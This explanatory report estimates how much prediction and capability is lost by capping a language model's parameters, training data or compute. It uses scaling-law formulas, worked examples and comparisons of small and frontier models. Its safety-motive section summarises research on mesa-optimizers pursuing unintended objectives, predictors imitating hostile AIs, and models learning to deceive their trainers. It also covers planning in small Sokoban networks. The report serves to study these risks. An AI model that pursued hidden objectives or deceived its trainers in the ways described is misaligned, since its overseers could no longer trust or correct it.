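# How much prediction and capability is lost by capping an AI model's size, data or compute

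## Why anyone would cap a predictor, and how the cost is measured

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. Chatbots and coding assistants start out as such predictors, and developers then train them further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Developers have improved predictors largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, which takes steeply rising amounts of computing power. Some AI safety proposals would instead cap a predictor's size, training text, computing power or accuracy, in the hope that a weaker predictor is less likely to develop goals or planning of its own.

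Capping a model's size, data or compute makes it predict less well than it might have, and limits what it can do. Measuring these losses requires some terms, starting with a unit for prediction error.

### Prediction error and what reduces it

A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. Suppose a passage begins "The ship sailed slowly into the", and the next word is "harbor". A model that gave "harbor" a probability of 0.50 has a loss of 0.69 nats, one that gave it 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Averaging over a large body of text that was not in the model's training data gives its loss in nats per token, which researchers also call cross-entropy.

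Gaps between competent models are usually far smaller than in this example. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats per token lower than another's gives the true next token about 10.5% more probability, taking the geometric average over tokens. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the gap adds up to 100 nats, so the better model gives the whole passage about 10^43 times more probability. Neither figure measures what the worse model can't do.

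A model's size is its number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers that training sets. D is the number of tokens in its training text. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and for a language model it comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The six is approximately the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To predict one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a model with ten billion parameters on 330 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^22 operations. Because parameters, tokens and operations are linked in this way, a limit on any one of them constrains what a developer can usefully do with the other two.

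A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data and compute. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026), a narrative review, traces the idea to Kaplan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably as all three grow. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that many large models were trained on too little text for their size, so a smaller model trained on more text could do better with the same compute. Compute-optimal training divides a fixed compute budget between model size and data to make loss as low as possible.

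These laws show diminishing returns, with the loss approaching a floor. Text is partly unpredictable (no model can predict with certainty which surname a novelist will pick), so some loss, called the irreducible loss, would remain however large the model. Everything above it is reducible. The next section gives a fitted formula, but the numbers here are invented, though realistic. Suppose the floor is 1.7 nats, a model's loss is 0.8 nats above it, and the reducible part halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. The first hundredfold increase takes the loss from 2.5 to 2.1, the second to 1.9, and the third to 1.8.

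### The safety motive

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for parameter settings that lower the loss. The fear is that training will produce a model that is also an optimizer, with an objective nobody chose. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". To show how the model's objective could differ from the one it was trained on, the paper gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Rewarding the agent for reaching doors could teach it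 to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior in training would look the same either way.

What they wrote about capacity suggests that a smaller model could be either less or more prone to this. A larger model can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to find one that is an optimizer. But a tight limit on size also pushes training towards compressed solutions, and search procedures are very compressed. A general method for solving mazes, for example, takes less room to write down than every turn through one long maze. They added that a model too small to represent its intended objective faithfully can at best pursue an approximation of it, and they called large capacity "both a blessing and a curse". They also guessed that penalizing the length of an algorithm's description favors mesa-optimizers, while penalizing its running time disfavors them. If so, limiting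 parameters and limiting computation per answer could have opposite effects, and a proposal to keep models "small" can easily fail to distinguish between the two limits.

The same paper contains a toy model that bears on limits to training compute, although its purpose there was to show why varied tasks favor search. Let P be the total effort that training applies, m the number of different situations the model must handle, and x the amount of searching the trained model does for itself in each one. Producing a model that can search that much uses up f(x) of the training effort, and whatever is left has to be shared among all the situations. The effort that reaches each situation is then

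(P − f(x)) / m + x,

and training favors the x that makes this largest. As m grows the first term shrinks, and searching at the time of use wins out. The authors drew that conclusion and warned that the assumptions were questionable. A further consequence follows if f rises ever more steeply. The best x is then the point where one more unit of search costs m units of training effort, and P has dropped out of the condition altogether. A smaller training budget leaves the attraction of search unchanged until the budget falls below f(x), the cost of producing the searcher at all. Nobody has measured f.

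A second worry applies even to a predictor with no hidden objective, which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. If asked to continue a document that only a very capable AI could have written, an accurate predictor will try to write what such an AI would have written, even if that AI would have hostile aims. They argued that this is dangerous even when the predictor is far from superintelligent, because it only has to understand that malign AIs could exist and might do dangerous things, which people already understand. They compared it to a human researcher doing their best to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would. It would be unwise to trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. On this account, a cap would have to be very low to remove the problem by itself.

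Their own remedies mostly concern what people ask of a predictor. One is to "ask for less", which means drawing out only abilities below the human level, even if the model could do more. Another is to train only on text from before AI systems were common, though they conceded that losing the newer data could make the model much less competitive. They doubted that any competent predictor could be free of optimization. A system predicting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow cannot simulate the whole world, so it has to choose what to model in detail. They expected this to make it a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity", but thought that this form of optimization might be manageable.

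Some of their reasoning does support a cap when applied to weaker models. They set aside the possibility that a human-level predictor is just a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting people should take some optimization, but a weak enough predictor might still be such a collection. They also noted that a model must understand its own situation before it can deceive its trainers, and that this understanding helps little with the prediction task, so there could be a long safe period before the model develops it. They expected that period to end because the understanding does eventually improve predictions.

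Nobody knows how low a protective cap would have to be. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers "very poorly understood". In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether signs of agency, such as objecting to being shut down, increase with the scale of a pretrained model.

### How small a planner can be

The best evidence that a low parameter count is no protection comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves later. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a family of recurrent networks for this game, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. The main version passes that state through three layers three times before each move. The networks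 learn from reward alone, and nobody gives them a model of the game's rules or a search procedure.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the main version and counted 1,285,125 parameters. They then fitted a probe, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state, to predict where each box would go. It predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe could be picking up information the network doesn't use, so they also edited the internal state to make the probe predict a different direction. The box moved in the new direction in about 49% of cases. The figure was 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level.

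The network also learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other comparable moments. When the researchers gave it six free steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design and reached a similar result. They defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them, and looked for evidence of each. In one level the network started on the obvious route for a box, dropped it as infeasible and worked out a longer one. Its planning resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from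 the targets at once. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found part of the mechanism. Particular channels of the internal state hold the planned moves, and the learned connections between them extend a path square by square from either end.

It is less clear whether this amounts to a mesa-optimizer. The 2024 study found no sign that the network generates several complete plans, scores them and picks the best, but it reports this conclusion with low confidence. The 2019 definition requires a search guided by an explicit objective, and repeatedly refining a single plan may not qualify. The difference seems small for most safety purposes, because the network still represents a course of action dozens of steps long and carries it out.

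A smaller version with one layer and 987,525 parameters planned less well. It still formed plans and improved them when it had more time, but they were reliable only over the short term. A network without recurrence had 3,068,421 parameters, more than twice as many as the main version, but after the same two billion training steps it solved only 59% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the main version's 77%. Parameter count does not measure a network's ability to store and reuse intermediate results, and this result fits a guess in the 2019 paper that this ability favors learned optimization.

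The comparison with text predictors is limited, because these networks learned from reward on a single puzzle that is hard to solve without looking ahead, and they could use their whole capacity for it. A language model with a million parameters has to fit spelling, grammar and many facts into the same space, and its training doesn't directly reward it for reaching a goal. The Sokoban results therefore show that a million parameters can be enough for a planner, but not that small language models plan. The eight-billion-parameter ceiling in the next section is about six thousand times the size of these networks. There is no evidence that any particular ceiling above a million parameters would rule out planning by size alone. Since no safe level is known, it makes sense to measure what is lost at several ceilings, from mild to severe, and leave open which of them would protect anyone.

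### Four measures of the cost

There are four ways to express the loss from a cap. Each compares the capped model with the frontier, the most capable models at a given date.

- The **loss gap** is the difference in nats per token between the capped model and a frontier model on the same text.
- The **compute multiple** converts that gap into resources: how many times more compute went into the frontier model than an uncapped model would need, using the same methods, to match the capped one.
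- The **lag** is how many months earlier the best model of any size had reached the capped model's score.
- The **capability gap** is the difference in what the two models can do, as measured by tasks, exams or paid work.

The first two differ more than one might expect, because of the floor. On the invented curve above, closing a gap of 0.1 nats takes about 2.4 times the compute when the weaker model is 0.8 nats above the floor, but a hundred times the compute when it is 0.2 above. A cap that raises loss only slightly can therefore save a great deal of hardware, and a rival may have to spend far more to get slightly ahead on loss.

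Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but a model's capability on a particular task can jump. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, gives the example of arithmetic in the models that led up to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute.

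If a cap had stopped one developer at half that budget while a competitor used all of it, the gap between their models could be measured in four ways. The compute multiple is 2. If both models are about 0.4 nats above the floor on the invented curve, the loss gap is 0.04 nats, which hardly anyone would notice in ordinary text. The lag can be estimated from two growth rates in the same article. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, and better algorithms contributed the equivalent of another doubling every nine months. Together they multiplied effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) by about eleven a year, so a factor of two is a lag of three to four months. The capability gap, on this one task, is the difference between a model that cannot do sums and one that has begun to.

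Some researchers object that the jump comes from the way the task is scored. A nearly right answer counts as wrong, so steady improvement doesn't show in the score until answers are fully correct. With partial credit, scores would rise gradually. That may well be correct as an account of what happens inside the models. The article's reply is that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a user who needs a sum wants the right answer. This reply seems sufficient for measuring how much capability a cap loses, as long as one task isn't treated as the whole of capability. When scores are averaged over hundreds of tasks, jumps in different places partly cancel out.

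Two models can also differ in loss without differing in capability. Once both do arithmetic perfectly, the capability gap on that task is zero, however far apart their losses are. Part of any loss gap comes from details few users care about. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a predictor lowers its loss by anticipating an author's choice of synonyms, formatting and grammar, none of which helps it accomplish a complex task. They expected those details to be easier to predict, so that as models improve, more of the remaining gains would have to come from modeling larger matters. If they are right, a gap of 0.04 nats may reflect a bigger difference in capability between two strong models than between two weak ones. Training after the prediction stage makes loss an even weaker guide to capability, because it can add a good deal of capability with comparatively little compute.

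The loss gap is the easiest of the four measures to calculate in advance and the hardest to interpret. Lag is easy to understand, but it depends on how fast other models improve, so a capped model can fall further behind within months without changing.

### One developer's ceiling and everybody's

How much is lost also depends on who is subject to the cap. A developer who adopts one alone falls further behind uncapped competitors every year that the frontier advances, and can lose customers, staff and investors to them. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a safe method of building AI has to be about as easy to carry out as the alternatives, and the resulting system has to be powerful enough to compete with other systems. A capped predictor easily meets the first requirement, because it is cheaper to train than an uncapped one, but it is likely to fail the second.

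Failing it is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The 2023 paper uses the term "timeout risk" for the danger that a careful team does too little and a less careful one causes the catastrophe in the meantime. It expresses the hope that other developers would copy the leader's way of building models, because few would spend heavily on an untried alternative when a proven one was available. That hope does not apply well to a developer who caps its models unilaterally, because it may no longer be the leader, and the approach that others see working will be the uncapped one.

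If a cap applies to every developer and holds, no one falls behind a rival. The loss is instead the medicine, software and science that larger models would have produced. Because those models don't exist, measuring lag means estimating when they would have arrived. Such a cap would also go well beyond current law. The compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, for instance, triggers duties such as reporting and evaluation, but training above it remains legal.

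Better algorithms affect a cap on one developer differently from a universal cap. If methods keep improving at the older rate, doubling effective compute every nine months, a fixed limit on training compute will allow sixteen times as much effective compute after three years. A developer capped alone gets that improvement, but so do its competitors, so the gap between them won't necessarily shrink. Under a universal cap, the same improvement reduces the capability lost to the limit each year, but it also brings everyone closer to whatever level of capability the limit was meant to prevent.

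## An eight-billion-parameter ceiling with plenty of text

The first ceiling limits a model to eight billion parameters and leaves its training text unlimited. In 2024 Meta trained such a model, the smallest of its Llama 3 family, on about 15 trillion tokens. Compute-optimal training would use far less text for a model of that size, but a small model is cheap to run afterwards, and other developers have made the same choice. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the size of new models, relative to the compute-optimal size for their training budgets, is halving roughly every 15 months.

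Since 2020, researchers have twice revised the formula for estimating how much a size limit worsens a model's predictions. The first version's estimate for an eight-billion-parameter limit was more than four times as high as the later versions' estimates.

### Three versions of the formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and measured their loss on web pages. For a model with plenty of text, limited only by its size, they fitted

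L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

In the formula from "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The formula has no floor, although the paper notes that loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. It predicts a loss of 2.03 nats per token for eight billion parameters and 1.41 for a trillion, so the ceiling raises the predicted loss by 0.62 nats per token compared with a trillion-parameter model. The paper also recommends using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, it recommends a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

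Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training text should instead grow in equal proportion. They had trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

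Their formula for loss has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The second term, A/N^α, is the loss added because a model with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor even after perfect training. The third, B/D^β, is the loss added by stopping training after D tokens. More text shrinks only the third term, so a model of fixed size cannot get below a loss of E + A/N^α. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

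Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants fit the underlying runs badly. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published scatter plot by reading off the position and color of each dot. Their refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. One cause of the bad fit was a setting that made the original fitting program stop too early, which the 2022 team confirmed. The other was that the 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The 2022 constants also imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, although the same team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit implies about 20.

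### Working the example

Using the 2022 constants, the size term for eight billion parameters is 406.4 / (8 × 10^9)^0.34, or about 0.175. The text term for 15 trillion tokens is 410.7 / (1.5 × 10^13)^0.28, or about 0.084. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.95. The table compares this result with three other cases.

| Model | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.95 | 2.02 |
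| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| 8 billion parameters, unlimited text | 1.86 | 1.99 |

A model under the ceiling should therefore predict about as well as Chinchilla, which has almost nine times the parameters. Consistent with this, Meta reported about 67% on the MMLU exam for its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before any chat training, within a point of Chinchilla's score. The two companies trained their models on different text, so this is only a rough check on the formula.

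With either set of constants, the loss is 0.14 nats per token higher for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a trillion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. The larger model gives the true next token about 15% more probability, on a geometric average.

Extra text cannot close that gap. On the 2022 constants, unlimited text would lower the small model's loss to 1.86 (1.87 with the unrounded constants), still above the trillion-parameter model's 1.81. In the refit, less of the remaining loss comes from a shortage of text, so going from 15 trillion tokens to unlimited text would lower the loss by only 0.03 nats. An eight-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla with about 26 trillion tokens on the 2022 constants, but no amount of text would be enough on the refit.

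Much of the 0.14-nat gap comes from the larger model's extra training compute. Training the trillion-parameter model takes 9 × 10^25 operations, 125 times as many as the 7.2 × 10^23 for the eight-billion-parameter model. With the smaller compute budget and no size limit, the best choice would be a model of roughly 36 billion parameters on the 2022 constants, or 81 billion on the refit, and its loss would be only 0.03 to 0.05 nats lower. The ceiling therefore makes little difference at that budget, but a developer with a hundred times more compute would lose most of the benefit of the extra compute.

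The ceiling's effect looks larger when expressed as a compute multiple. Without the cap, a developer could match the small model's predicted loss with about 3.6 × 10^23 operations using the 2022 constants, or 1.3 × 10^23 using the refit. The trillion-parameter model used about 250 times the first figure and nearly 700 times the second. The two fits agree on the loss gap to two decimal places, but their compute multiples differ almost threefold.

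### Beyond the fitted range

A trillion parameters is more than 60 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula, and 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the length of the longest training run. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens also sees 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the 2022 runs ranged from about 0.04 to 341, according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026). The refit uses a subset of the same runs, so it doesn't independently confirm the 0.14.

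Fits that look equally good inside the range of the data can diverge widely outside it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit, but better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. The trillion-parameter example extrapolates further than any of these, to well over a thousand times the compute of the 2022 runs.

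The evidence is better for the small model's side of the comparison, because researchers have deliberately overtrained small models. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, some on as many as 640 tokens per parameter. Heavier overtraining raised the loss at a given amount of compute, but at each fixed ratio of text to size, reducible loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate. They used small runs to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times the compute of all the runs used for the prediction.

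Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) went further in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling. The larger models went to 1,000 at most and showed no plateau either. However, extra text improved the models less than the usual formula predicts when its constants are fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters. No version of the formula fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

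Their size term, fitted to all their runs, is 33.66/N^0.18, which falls much more slowly than Chinchilla's as models grow. It puts the gap between eight billion and a trillion parameters at 0.32 nats, more than twice the Chinchilla figure. Their largest model had six billion parameters, so this is an even longer extrapolation. They also used different text and a slightly different design.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, give a reason to think that 0.14 is too low. The Chinchilla formula adds the size and text terms, which implies that another trillion tokens helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. At Meta, they measured how loss changes when size and text vary together and found that larger models gain more from extra text. They therefore proposed

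L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which reduces to the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. On their own runs k came out at about 0.31, and errors on much larger held-out models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The additive formula, fitted to those runs, prices the eight-billion ceiling at 0.17 nats; the new one prices it at about 0.34.

The evidence for the higher estimate isn't conclusive. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula did no better than the old one. k and E can also trade off against each other, because none of the paper's own runs was large enough to show where loss levels off. A fair reading is that the ceiling raises loss by between 0.14 and about 0.35 nats compared with a trillion-parameter model trained on the same text, and that if the Chinchilla figure is wrong, it is probably too low.

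### Rare facts and rare skills

Average loss mostly reflects common words and common knowledge, which small models handle well. A size limit hurts performance more on facts and skills that rarely appear in the training text.

A model's size limits how many facts it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of that information the models could reproduce in answers. The limit was about two bits per parameter, and reaching it took around 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, models stored about one bit per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. If a typical fact takes 40 bits to specify (one choice among a trillion), the model can store 400 million facts, provided it stores nothing else.

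Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured raw storage. They trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could lower its loss only by memorizing. Capacity came to about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 29 billion bits for an eight-billion-parameter model. At a loss of 1.95 nats per token, 15 trillion tokens contain about 4 × 10^13 bits that the model couldn't predict, and it can store less than a thousandth of them. More text would expose the model to each fact more often but wouldn't increase its capacity.

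Skills also compete for space in a model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple network that learns many tasks at once, where each task requires a number of internal features. The network does best when it keeps the most useful features it has room for, where a feature's usefulness is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. In an invented example with two tasks, one makes up 95% of the data and the other 5%, and successive features of each task help by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task then score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the best feature of the rare task scores 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all on the common task and learns nothing of the rare one, however long it trains. If it had room for a fifth, it would add the best feature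 of the rare task.

In their theory, each rare feature therefore has a critical network size, below which a network trained on a given mixture of data won't retain it. The small network could represent the rare task if it trained on nothing else. In the mixture, each rare example moves the network towards the task, but the common examples that follow reverse the change before the next rare one arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks, so common examples hardly change it any more, and what it learns from the rare examples accumulates.

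They then looked for the same effect in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of new tasks, such as judging which of two arbitrary tokens comes first in a hidden ordering. The most frequent tasks appeared about a thousand times in each batch, and the rarest once in ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks and could apply them to pairs they had never seen. At the same overall frequency, models learned less from a hundred examples together every hundred batches than from one example in every batch.

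The experiments stop at four billion parameters and include no heavily overtrained models, so nobody yet knows which skills fall below the critical size for a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to the theory, a developer who knows which rare skills matter can help the model learn them by adding more examples to the training text. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. It works only for skills the developer thought of, and once the model is full, each addition displaces something else.

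Tests of factual recall show how uneven the loss is. SimpleQA contains more than 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI chose to be hard for its own models. In Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters answered 2.2%, 4.0%, 6.3% and 10.0% correctly without looking anything up. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model of undisclosed size, scored 62.5% the same year. Google also trained its larger models on more text, so size doesn't explain the whole trend. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, with size fixed at 27 billion parameters, the score rose from 56.9% to 67.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but only from 9.2% to 10.0% on SimpleQA. Better training evidently improved the model's ability to work through exam questions much more than its recall of obscure facts.

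### Looking facts up

In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a set of documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model therefore doesn't have to store the documents' contents.

The advantage of looking things up was already visible in 2022. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine, Chinchilla answered at best 35.5% correctly from memory. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with the best system that could look things up, which scored 54.4% using a language model of under a billion parameters. On TriviaQA, another question set, Chinchilla scored 64.6% and the smaller system scored 72.5%. The smaller system also had the advantage of being trained specifically on such questions, while Chinchilla saw at most 64 examples.

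Retrieval can also lower prediction loss. In *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (2021), Borgeaud and colleagues gave a model with 7.5 billion parameters, just under the ceiling, a database of two trillion tokens to search as it predicted. It performed about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on a broad collection of text. Part of the gain came from copying passages that appeared in both the database and the test text, so the result overstates the model's understanding.

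For factual questions, retrieval can more than make up for the ceiling. Dao and Vu (2025, *Jan-nano Technical Report*) trained a four-billion-parameter model to use a search tool, and it answered 83.2% of SimpleQA correctly, about 20 points more than GPT-4.5 working from memory. SimpleQA suits search unusually well because every question has one short answer that can be found on the web. A larger model with the same search tool would have the advantages of both size and search, so a capped developer gains less on rivals than these scores suggest.

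Retrieval helps less when a model has stored nothing about a subject, because it may not connect a question to that subject and search for it. Similarly, a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't look it up. Documents also can't easily replace a skill. For example, a description of a proof technique is of little use to a model that can't follow the proof.

### Which parameters count

So far this report has described a model's size with one number, but many recent models need two because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network consist of many blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on any one token.

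OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025 would fit under an eight-billion-parameter ceiling only if it counted active parameters rather than total parameters. Ruiloba Portilla notes that gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters in total and 3.6 billion active, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion in total and 5.1 billion active.

Mixture-of-experts models take little compute to train for their size because the N in C ≈ 6 × N × D counts only active parameters, the ones each token passes through. Stored knowledge depends mainly on total parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts, which used under 9% of its parameters on each token, could hold about three quarters as many facts as an ordinary model of the same total size. OpenAI's own scores are consistent with this. The larger gpt-oss model has only 1.4 times the active parameters of the smaller one but 5.6 times the total,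 and it answered 16.8% of SimpleQA correctly against 6.7%. It also had nine times the training compute, which may explain part of the gap.

The distinction between total and active parameters also affects the worked example. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. But it uses only 32 billion of its parameters on each token, so training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is about four times what the eight-billion-parameter model needs, and a thirtieth of what a trillion-parameter model would need if it used all its parameters on every token. The Chinchilla formula has a single parameter count, N, and was fitted to models without experts. With Kimi K2's active parameters as N, the formula predicts a loss 0.07 nats lower than the capped model's. With its total parameters, the difference is 0.14 nats. The true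 figure is probably somewhere between.

The safety motive could justify limiting either total or active parameters, since the total affects how many algorithms a model can represent and the active count affects how much it can compute for each token. If a rule specifies only "eight billion parameters", a developer can choose the less restrictive reading and cap the active parameters while letting the total grow.

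## Models that fit on one consumer graphics card

A graphics card's memory limits a model's total parameters, not just its active ones. Developers have released many models small enough to run on a single gaming card, and their test scores show directly how far this limit sets them behind frontier models.

### What fits on a card

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI calculated how large a model the best gaming cards could hold. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which sold for under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch assumed that users compress a model to about four bits per parameter, which in practice takes 0.54 bytes per parameter. The card also needs 7.1 gigabytes for intermediate results on a text of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 for other software. The remaining memory can hold roughly 40 billion parameters. The older RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, can hold about 27 billion.

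Long answers reduce the size of model that fits on a card. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Epoch noted that some averaged 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, the intermediate results take up about 15 gibibytes of memory, which by the same arithmetic leaves an RTX 5090 with room for only about 25 billion parameters.

### Six to twelve months behind

Epoch compared the best small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best models of any size on four measures. Two were exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the second of which consists of graduate-level science questions. The third was the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests, including those two. The fourth was LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

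For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line to the top small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then calculated the average distance between the lines in months. The small models lagged by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena.

Individual models in Epoch's data are consistent with this. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, a little over seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The best score by that July was 87%, 13 percentage points higher than EXAONE's. Models near the eight-billion-parameter ceiling did somewhat worse. An 8.2-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 was about eight and a half months behind the best models on GPQA Diamond and a year behind on MMLU-Pro.

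The longer average lag on LM Arena overstates how far behind small models were by the end of the period, because they were gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80. The best small model in the data reached a rating of 1,382 less than eight months after the frontier passed that level. GPT-5 had 1,461, and on LM Arena's Elo scale a gap of that size means that users would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time.

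Epoch's method makes the capability lost to a size limit look smaller than it would be under a fixed cap. Epoch raised its limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090, so part of the small models' progress came from the higher limit. It also took scores from leaderboards and developers instead of running the models on the cards, so its figures probably leave out any loss from compression.

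### Small models at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, showed no repeat of the measurement as of November 2026. Newer scores are available on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores, so models given different tests can share one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar approach, which Epoch uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

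The small models' scores below are from early December 2026 and come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, the German version of its comparison of small open models. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) gave the two large models' scores on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Model | Total parameters | Progress Index |
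|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | 368 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 323 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 26 billion | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 299 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 273 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 256 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 253 |

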